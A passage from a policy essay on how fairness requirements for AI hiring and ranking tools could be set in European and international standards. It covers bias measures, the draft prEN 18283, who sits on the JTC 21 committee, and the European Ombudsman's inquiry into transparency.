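If a tool has the same precision and recall for both groups but prevalence (p) differs between them, its false positive rates must also differ, unless it produces no false positives or no true positives. A provider can improve the tool, but as long as it is imperfect, somebody has to decide which inequality matters least.

### Who decides who is qualified

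The example assumes that 50 people in one group and 30 in the other are qualified. In practice, applicants have no influence over these numbers. The employer affects them by writing the job requirements, recruiters by applying those requirements to the CVs, and the provider by training the tool, which may involve employers' past hiring records.

Suppose the job requires five years of continuous experience. The employer changes this to five years in total, because it has no evidence that a break makes people worse at the job. Two more people in the first group and 12 more in the second now qualify, so a perfect tool selects 52 people from the first group and 42 from the second. The ratio rises from 0.6 to 0.81, even though nobody has changed the software or lowered the standard of work.

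Courts can review such requirements. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the US Supreme Court held that a power company had acted unlawfully by requiring a high-school diploma and passing scores on general tests for its better jobs. The requirements excluded Black applicants at a much higher rate, and the company hadn't shown that they were related to job performance. But a court acts only after someone brings a case, and the provider of a ranking tool has to choose a definition before it can run its first test. A standard could require the provider to record the definition, who chose it and what evidence links it to job performance.

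### A fixed measure and threshold

The simplest fairness requirement would set the same measure and threshold for everyone. Assessors would reach consistent verdicts, employers could compare tools, and a provider couldn't choose a measure that favored its tool. New York's Local Law 144 sets a measure but no threshold.

A general standard would have trouble setting a fixed fairness requirement well. Equal selection rates may make sense for showing job advertisements, where nobody has applied yet, but they make less sense for choosing among surgeons, where patients have a strong interest in the surgeons' qualifications. A fixed requirement is more promising for one sector and one type of decision, such as shortlisting for office jobs, with an exception for differences that the employer can justify.

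None of the main bias standards takes this approach. ISO/IEC TR 24027, a 2021 Technical Report, describes ways to measure bias, including equal selection rates and equal recall. According to *Operationalising AI bias standards* (Smith, 2023), it also emphasises decisions that people make with the help of AI. Europe adopted the report as CEN-CENELEC's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24027:2023* (2023). Its range of measures is useful, but a Technical Report can't require anyone to choose from them. ISO/IEC TS 12791, which Europe adopted as CEN-CENELEC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024), covers ways to address bias, such as changing the data or the training. It applies to organisations of all types and sizes and doesn't set one maximum gap for all of them.

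### Letting the provider choose and justify

Draft prEN 18283, the European standard on bias, lets the provider choose its fairness measures but attaches conditions. Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*, describes the version that opened for public comment in October 2026. The provider must identify the groups at risk, starting from the list in Article 21 of the EU Charter, which includes sex, ethnic origin, disability and age. For each risk, it must choose a measure, justify the choice and set its error tolerance before testing. It must record all this in a "bias profile" in the technical documentation. The draft states that a provider can't optimise every measure at once.

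The draft is stricter than it first appears because, according to Napolitano, a provider has to show that its system is acceptable, where other tests might presume that it is. Suppose the tolerance is ten points. In the earlier test on 50 women and 50 men, the gap was four points, with an interval from −16 to 24. An ordinary significance test would find no significant difference, so a provider could report no evidence of bias. Under a rule that puts the burden of proof on the provider, the tool fails, because the true gap could easily be more than ten points. The test on 5,000 of each also found a four-point gap, but with an interval of two to six. The tool passes because the whole interval is within the tolerance, even though the ordinary test would report a significant difference. Requiring proof from the provider therefore rewards large tests, whereas presuming that the tool is fair rewards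 small ones. The drafters have put Rudner's argument into practice by deciding which mistake is worse.

Other parts are weaker. The draft requires tests of the data and the system's output, but only recommends testing its real-world outcomes, so the ranking company could conform without finding out whether recruiters invite the women its tool ranks highly. According to CEN-CENELEC's abstract, the draft also covers "bias unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification", but a company may want something that a regulator considers discriminatory. Napolitano gives the example of Facebook in France, which showed advertisements for preschool teaching jobs to women 93% of the time and those for mechanics' jobs 6% of the time. The French equalities regulator found this discriminatory. Meta replied that its algorithms aim to reach the people most interested in an advertisement,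 which suggests that the system was doing more or less what Meta had specified.

The abstract places the definition in the context of the AI Act. Starting from the Charter's list should make it harder for a provider to choose a definition that excludes a problem, but the outcome depends on whether an authority is willing to reject the provider's reasons.

### Requiring disclosure

In *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default* (2024), Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue that European standards bodies have usually avoided hard ethical questions by following whatever consensus they could find, and that developers will end up answering those questions themselves if the bodies do the same for AI. They therefore want standards to set minimum requirements for testing, documentation and public reporting, so that people closer to each use of a system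 can make the ethical decisions.

For the ranking tool, a standard could require the provider to publish selection rates, precision and recall for each group, along with the definition of "qualified". An employer could then choose a tool that suits its priorities. In Germany, works councils have a legal say in an employer's guidelines for selecting staff, so a council could use the figures to object to a tool that finds far fewer of the qualified women.

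This comes close to Jeffrey's advice to report the evidence and let others decide, and it shares the weakness that the people who decide may not be the people at risk. Works councils mainly represent current employees, and applicants rarely see the figures before they apply. Disclosure requirements also do little if nobody enforces them, as the scarcity of published audits in New York suggests.

It would still improve on the current draft. Napolitano writes that the bias profile stays between the provider and the authorities, so applicants have no right to know in advance which measure the provider chose or what gap it considers acceptable. A provider that has already written the profile could publish a summary at very little extra cost.

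### Requiring a process for eliciting values

IEEE 7000, published in 2021, sets out a process for dealing with ethical concerns during system design. An organisation following it describes how people will use the system and who could be affected. The organisation then asks stakeholders which values are at stake, using several ethical theories to prompt them to consider things such as the system's consequences, people's duties and the system's effects on character. It ranks the values, turns them into requirements and records the value behind each design choice.

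Suppose the ranking company interviews 30 recent job applicants, and several say that they mind a rejection less if a person has read their application. The company could then require the software to send any CV it can't fully read to a recruiter rather than reject the applicant. An assessor can test this by feeding the software damaged files. A process standard can therefore lead to a substantive requirement, in this case one that a committee of engineers might never have thought of.

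But IEEE 7000 doesn't determine which values take priority. Employers want short lists, applicants want a careful reading, and the company building the tool ranks these wishes. Two companies could hold the same interviews, write down the same values and build very different tools, and both could conform to the standard.

| Design | Who chooses the measure and limit | What an assessor can check | How a poor tool could still conform |
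|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed measure and threshold | The committee | The test result | It does badly on a measure the committee left out |
| Provider's choice, with reasons (prEN 18283) | The provider | The result against the provider's tolerance, and the reasons | The provider sets a generous tolerance |
| Disclosure (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt) | Employers and others who read the figures | That the figures are accurate and public | Nobody reads or acts on them |
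| Eliciting values (IEEE 7000) | The organisation, after hearing stakeholders | The steps, and any requirements that result | The organisation ranks applicants' interests low |

### Whether delegated choice is only more procedure

One objection to the approach in prEN 18283 and prEN 18228 is that it reintroduces the problem with management-system standards. A company that sets its own criteria, meets them and documents its reasons has done much the same as one certified to ISO/IEC 42001 with a 20-point limit. Choosing the measure as well gives it even more freedom. The imperfect tool described above has equal recall and equal precision in both groups, but its selection-rate ratio is 0.6. Its provider could pass by justifying its choice of recall and precision without mentioning selection rates.

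Fixing the tolerance before the test has limited value because a provider that has sold three earlier versions already has a good idea of how the fourth will perform.

The objection is right about completely free choice, but a standard can restrict the choice without removing it. It could set a floor that every provider has to meet, whatever measure the provider prefers. For example, it could cap the recall gap at 15 points and let each provider set a stricter limit. The ranking company's 20-point limit would then be invalid, however well the company had argued for it. A fairly loose floor can still be useful, because it only has to exclude tools that hardly anyone would defend.

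A standard could also require the provider to show that its tool does at least as well as the employer's previous method, or as other versions the provider could have sold. Suppose the provider has built one version that finds 42% of qualified applicants with a 12-point gap, and another that finds 41% with a 4-point gap. To sell the first, it would have to explain why one extra point of recall justifies a gap eight points wider. Similarly, under US discrimination law, an employer can lose a case by refusing to adopt an equally effective method that discriminates less.

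Comparators can mislead if the baseline is poor. If the employer's recruiters produced a 25-point gap, a tool with a 20-point gap is an improvement but still a bad tool. In the introduction to prEN 18228, CEN-CENELEC write that the provider takes the generally acknowledged state of the art into account. The state of the art is a better baseline, but nobody can know what it is in fair ranking while providers keep their results private.

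Requiring providers to give reasons is the weakest of these constraints. An assessor can easily check that a provider has written some, but the Nimrod safety case showed that a long document can contain very bad reasoning. The requirement works better when providers must answer a specific question, such as why they rejected the version with the smaller gap, and when someone with different interests reads the answer.

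For the ranking tool, a clause that combined all of these could read:

> The provider shall choose a fairness measure, state the limit for that measure before testing and publish its reasons. Whatever the measure, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the recall gap shall not exceed 15 points for any group tested. The provider shall test at least three versions of the tool. If it doesn't sell the one with the smallest gap, it shall publish the results for all of them and explain its choice.

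A provider could game parts of this clause, for example by building two bad versions to make the third look good, so an assessor would have to examine how the provider developed each version. But a tool with an 18-point gap would fail, which it wouldn't under a standard that left the limit entirely to the provider. The clause also leaves the provider free to choose the model, the training data and a stricter limit. The committee would have to defend its choice of 15 points, and it could begin by publishing how many qualified people a gap of that size would keep off the shortlist, which is up to 150 of every 1,000 qualified women.

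## Who may set the values in a standard

A committee that capped the recall gap at 15 points would be deciding how unequally a hiring tool may treat women and men. Critics of the EU's approach think a standards committee shouldn't make that decision, however good its reasons. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some AI standards settle questions about people's rights.
2. Only bodies that answer to the public should settle such questions.
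3. Standards committees are private, consist largely of people from industry and work behind closed doors.
4. So standards committees should not settle them.

Galvagna (2023) made an early version of this argument in *Inclusive AI governance*. She wrote that EU lawmakers appeared to rely on technical standards for guidance on protecting fundamental rights, although the bodies that write those standards "seem to lack the expertise and legitimacy" for such decisions.

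### Whether AI standards settle questions of rights

A limit on the gap between women and men concerns people's rights, while a format for recording the time of an event in a log has little to do with them. Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, wrote in a September 2025 letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the committee would have to make "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones.

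A committee may try to avoid those choices by not setting a limit, as the European drafts on risk and bias do. The ranking company then picks the limit. If it picks 20 points and follows the rest of a standard listed in the Official Journal, an authority that finds 20 points excessive has to prove its case. So leaving out the number also affects applicants' rights, though less than writing "20 points" into the standard would. A court can still find the ranking unlawful, but only if someone discovers the problem and sues. As Napolitano points out, the bias in Facebook's job advertisements was discovered only because a campaign group investigated.

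### Whether only accountable bodies may settle them

People can't vote out a standards committee that weakens their rights, as they can a government, which is a good reason to keep the main decisions with parliaments. But unelected people also make decisions about rights every day. A judge decides whether a hospital really needs the qualification it demands, and a civil servant decides which complaints to investigate. No parliament is likely to set error limits for hiring tools, X-ray readers and exam software and update them every two years.

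The second premise is therefore too strong. A more defensible version is that elected bodies may let others decide the details if they set limits on those decisions, can see how others make them and can take them back. The European consumer organisation ANEC holds a similar view. CEN-CENELEC's *ANEC’s position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012* reports that ANEC wants standardisation to follow political decisions and the Commission to keep final responsibility for compliance with EU law and the Charter of Fundamental Rights.

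The AI Act sets rather loose bounds, since it gives no limit for the gap.

### Who sits on the European committee

In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported that it had identified 143 people on JTC 21, the European committee on AI standards. According to Euronews (2025), 54 of them represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together 55%. Almost a quarter of those 78 people came from US companies, including four each from Microsoft and IBM. Civil society made up 9% of the members and academia 16%.

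The committee's own survey seems to contradict this. Its task group on inclusiveness sent members a questionnaire in March 2025, and the European Commission reports that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

Neither figure is reliable enough to settle the matter. CEO had no public list of members' employers to work from, and it missed many people. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) puts the number of registered experts at more than 200. If there were exactly 200, including everyone CEO found, companies and consultancies would make up between 39% and 68% of the committee, depending on how many of the other 57 came from industry.

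The Commission's account of the survey gives no response rate or separate figures for each group. The full results are on a platform that requires a login. The shares also depend on whether self-employed consultants, who may have AI companies as clients, count as independent. In CEO's count, moving the 24 consultants from industry to the independents would raise the non-industry share from 45% to 62%. The two figures could therefore describe much the same committee. The Commission acknowledged in January 2025 that industry still had the majority.

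A headcount is also a poor measure of influence. National standards bodies vote on the finished text, but experts write it in working groups, often over several years. A company that sells AI can treat an expert's time as a business cost, but a trade union can't. In CEN-CENELEC's slides *Annex III Organizations* (2026), the trade union confederation ETUC calls the system "pay to play". ETUC has the equivalent of 3.6 full-time staff overseeing its standards work in all fields, and about 14 to 17 experts on committees.

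ETUC is one of four organisations that receive EU funding to represent workers, consumers, the environment and small businesses in standardisation. They can join any working group and comment on any draft. They can also submit a formal opinion, which voters see but which doesn't count towards the result. ETUC says this right has "limited teeth" and seldom uses it.

Industry may well hold a majority in JTC 21, but these organisations have more than a token role. ETUC has led the inclusiveness group since it began. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, chairs the working group responsible for the standards on risk management and quality management. Equinet, the network of European equality bodies, and the children's rights group 5Rights also take part.

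### What the EU Court has ruled

The argument about secrecy depends partly on two judgments of the Court of Justice of the EU. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), an Irish builder sued a supplier over stone that damaged a youth centre. A harmonised standard covered the stone, and the Irish court asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret that standard. The Court held that it could, because a harmonised standard forms part of EU law even though a private organisation wrote it. It also referred to the Commission's "detailed monitoring" of that organisation's work.

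In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profit organisations asked the Commission for free access to four harmonised standards, three on toys and one on nickel. The Commission refused, partly to protect the standards body's commercial interests. The Court ruled that an overriding public interest justified disclosure, since people need to be able to read the law.

The 2024 ruling should help an applicant read EN 18286, now that the Official Journal lists it. It helps her much less with the draft standard on bias, because the committee will have decided how much freedom to give the provider before she has a right to read that standard as law. She can comment on the draft during the public enquiry, but she can't find out who argued for the wording or who employs them.

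### The Ombudsman's inquiry

CEO took this problem to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions but can't overrule them. In its July 2025 complaint, CEO asked the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, open up minutes and working documents, and ensure a better balance of interests. The Ombudsman opened case 1974/2025/MIK on 26 September with 13 questions. She noted that the Commission had told CEO it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produce or how they produce it, which seemed hard to reconcile with the Court's rulings.

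In its February 2026 reply, the European Commission accepted that it has a central role before, during and after drafting. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as observers, and about a dozen reviewed all the draft standards in February 2025. But it would not treat minutes and drafts as part of EU law, because a standard has no legal effect until the Official Journal lists it. It argued that publishing these documents would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests. It also said it didn't hold the experts' affiliations, because the committee's platform shows only which national body appointed each person.

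The Commission rejected CEO's idea of borrowing the rules for its own expert groups. Members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude every company that sells AI. That is a good reason to allow conflicts of interest, but not to keep them secret. A public register could state that an expert works for a company that sells hiring software while still letting the expert draft. On publishing experts' interests, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN-CENELEC's business model. It had earlier also cited data protection, which is a reasonable objection to publishing names but a weak one to publishing the number of experts from each type of employer.

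The Ombudsman wasn't fully satisfied. In *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter of 30 April 2026, she pointed out that the Court had ruled only on finished standards and had taken no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants. The Commission's view that no overriding public interest applies to these documents is therefore its own reading of the law.

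She closed the case on 25 November 2026. According to the summary of the decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration. She accepted that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and that it is working to involve civil society more in the process. She also encouraged it to use its existing means to make the standards bodies more transparent, and made a series of suggestions.

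The announcement two days later had the headline *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The headline doesn't mention that CEO lost on the main question, which was whether the Commission had acted improperly. The Commission is also free to ignore the suggestions. The Ombudsman was examining the Commission's conduct, so the inquiry did not settle whether a private committee should make choices about rights.

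New legislation could change more than the inquiry did. On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a regulation to replace the 2012 rules on European standardisation. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) says the proposal includes new transparency and inclusivity requirements. The European Parliament and the Council still have to agree to it.

### Expertise, consensus and voluntary use

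The Commission defends industry's role by arguing that turning law into technical specifications takes specialist knowledge, much of it held by companies. That is true of many clauses. An engineer who has built ranking tools knows how test data leak into training data and how small a gap current methods can achieve, but has no special knowledge of how many qualified women an employer may fairly pass over. A committee could rely on industry for the test method and get the limit from elsewhere.

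Standards bodies also work by consensus, which ISO and IEC define as general agreement without sustained opposition from any important part of the interests concerned. This stops a small majority from outvoting everyone else, but it also lets well-organised opponents block a strict limit. Applicants, meanwhile, depend on someone else to speak for them. The easiest compromise is often to let each provider set its own limit. National members can reject a text, as they did with the first draft of EN 18286, but they can't make a committee agree on a number.

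Harmonised standards are also voluntary, though the Ombudsman's opening letter notes that following one can in practice be the only way to show compliance. That is less of a problem for the ranking company, which assesses itself whichever method it uses. But only the company chooses whether to follow a standard, and an applicant can't opt out of it and usually doesn't know which one was used.

### What the Commission can refuse or replace

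The most important safeguard is the Commission's review of the finished text against a checklist agreed with CEN-CENELEC. A standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests should be reproducible, and its requirements should concern the product rather than the company's competence or resources. The Commission has withheld the presumption of conformity, for instance from the vague criteria for citizens' band radios.

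This review works better on unclear wording than on values. The Commission says it may not interfere with a standard's technical content as long as the standard follows EU law and covers the legal requirements. Officials could object that the choice was arbitrary if the committee let providers decide the size of the gap entirely for themselves. But if the standard said "15 points", they would need a legal reason to prefer ten, and the AI Act doesn't supply one. After publication, a member state or the European Parliament can lodge a formal objection, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

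Article 41 of the AI Act also lets the Commission write its own requirements, called common specifications. It can do so if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline, depart from the request, or deliver standards that "insufficiently address fundamental rights concerns". Even then, it can't do so if the Official Journal already lists a harmonised standard covering the same requirements, or is expected to list one within a reasonable time. So the Commission can't simply write a stricter rule on top of a standard it has already accepted.

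Common specifications give the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards, but they are harder to avoid because a provider that doesn't follow them has to justify that its own solution is at least equivalent. The Commission must consult the Act's advisory forum, and a committee of member states votes on the draft. If the Commission set the 15-point limit this way, voters and journalists would at least know who was responsible. But officials would need much of the same industry expertise, and companies would lobby them about the limit.

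The Commission has been reluctant to use this power. In February 2026 it had no plans for common specifications on AI, despite the delays, and preferred to fill gaps with guidance. It would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. Its October proposal would clarify when it can use common specifications as a fallback, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026).

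### What trade unions want to keep out of standards

Some people think certain subjects don't belong in standards at all, and making committees more open wouldn't satisfy them. In its slides, ETUC places matters that employers and unions negotiate, sometimes with governments, outside the limits of standardisation. The examples are ISO projects on workforce allocation and performance management, and a standard on human trafficking, forced labour and modern slavery.

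The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), which advises the EU on behalf of employers, workers and other groups, takes a similar position. In *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market*, the EESC insists that standards must not regulate or interfere with workers' rights, working conditions or collective bargaining. It also wants each request for a standard to be checked against fundamental rights before the standards bodies start work.

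For the ranking tool, this would rule out a standard that prescribed how heavily employers should weigh experience against qualifications, since a works council may want to negotiate that. A standard method for measuring the gap between women and men would intrude much less, and the works council could use the results in negotiations. ETUC evidently accepts this kind of work, because it takes an active part in JTC 21.

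The unions' argument is strongest where bargaining takes place, but bargaining doesn't reach everyone. Many small employers have no works council, and job applicants don't yet belong to the workforce that a council represents. If standards don't set hiring criteria and nobody negotiates them, the employer and the software company choose them.

### One international standard for different countries

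European committees can at least refer to a shared Charter and a common court, but ISO and IEC write standards for countries that have neither. In December 2025 the two organisations and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, issued a joint statement at a summit on AI standards in Seoul. They committed to including the social side of AI in standards as well as the technical side, and to understanding better how standards and human rights affect each other.

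Countries agree on some principles. Nearly all, though not the United States, have ratified the UN convention on discrimination against women, which calls for the same selection criteria for women and men in employment. An international standard could turn part of this requirement into a test, in which a laboratory submits 1,000 CVs to a hiring system twice, changing only the applicant's sex, and requires each CV to receive the same score both times. A government that had ratified the convention could hardly object to the test on principle.

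Agreement gets harder when the standard has to name groups and set limits. New York requires auditors to compare selection rates by race and ethnicity, but French law forbids collecting data on ethnic origin, with narrow exceptions. A fairness test in India that ignored caste would miss an important kind of discrimination, yet the EU Charter's list of protected characteristics doesn't name caste. Some countries require employers to favour the country's own nationals, which other countries would treat as discrimination.

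Building standards offer a way to deal with this. The Eurocodes, Europe's standards for designing buildings and bridges, give common calculation methods but leave certain safety values open. Each country sets these in a national annex, because its government remains responsible for how safe its buildings must be. An international AI standard could similarly fix how to measure recall, how many people to test and how to report the uncertainty. A German annex could then list the groups and cap the gap at 10 points, while another country could choose different groups and a 15-point cap. The ranking company could use one test method everywhere and compare the results with each country's limits.

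In a democracy, such an annex would give the choice to someone voters can hold responsible. But it would not protect people whose own government wants to exclude them. A country could leave a persecuted minority off its list, and a tool that ranked members of that minority last would still conform there. ISO and IEC could prevent this with a minimum list that no annex may shorten, but they would need the agreement of their national members, including the standards bodies of countries that persecute minorities.
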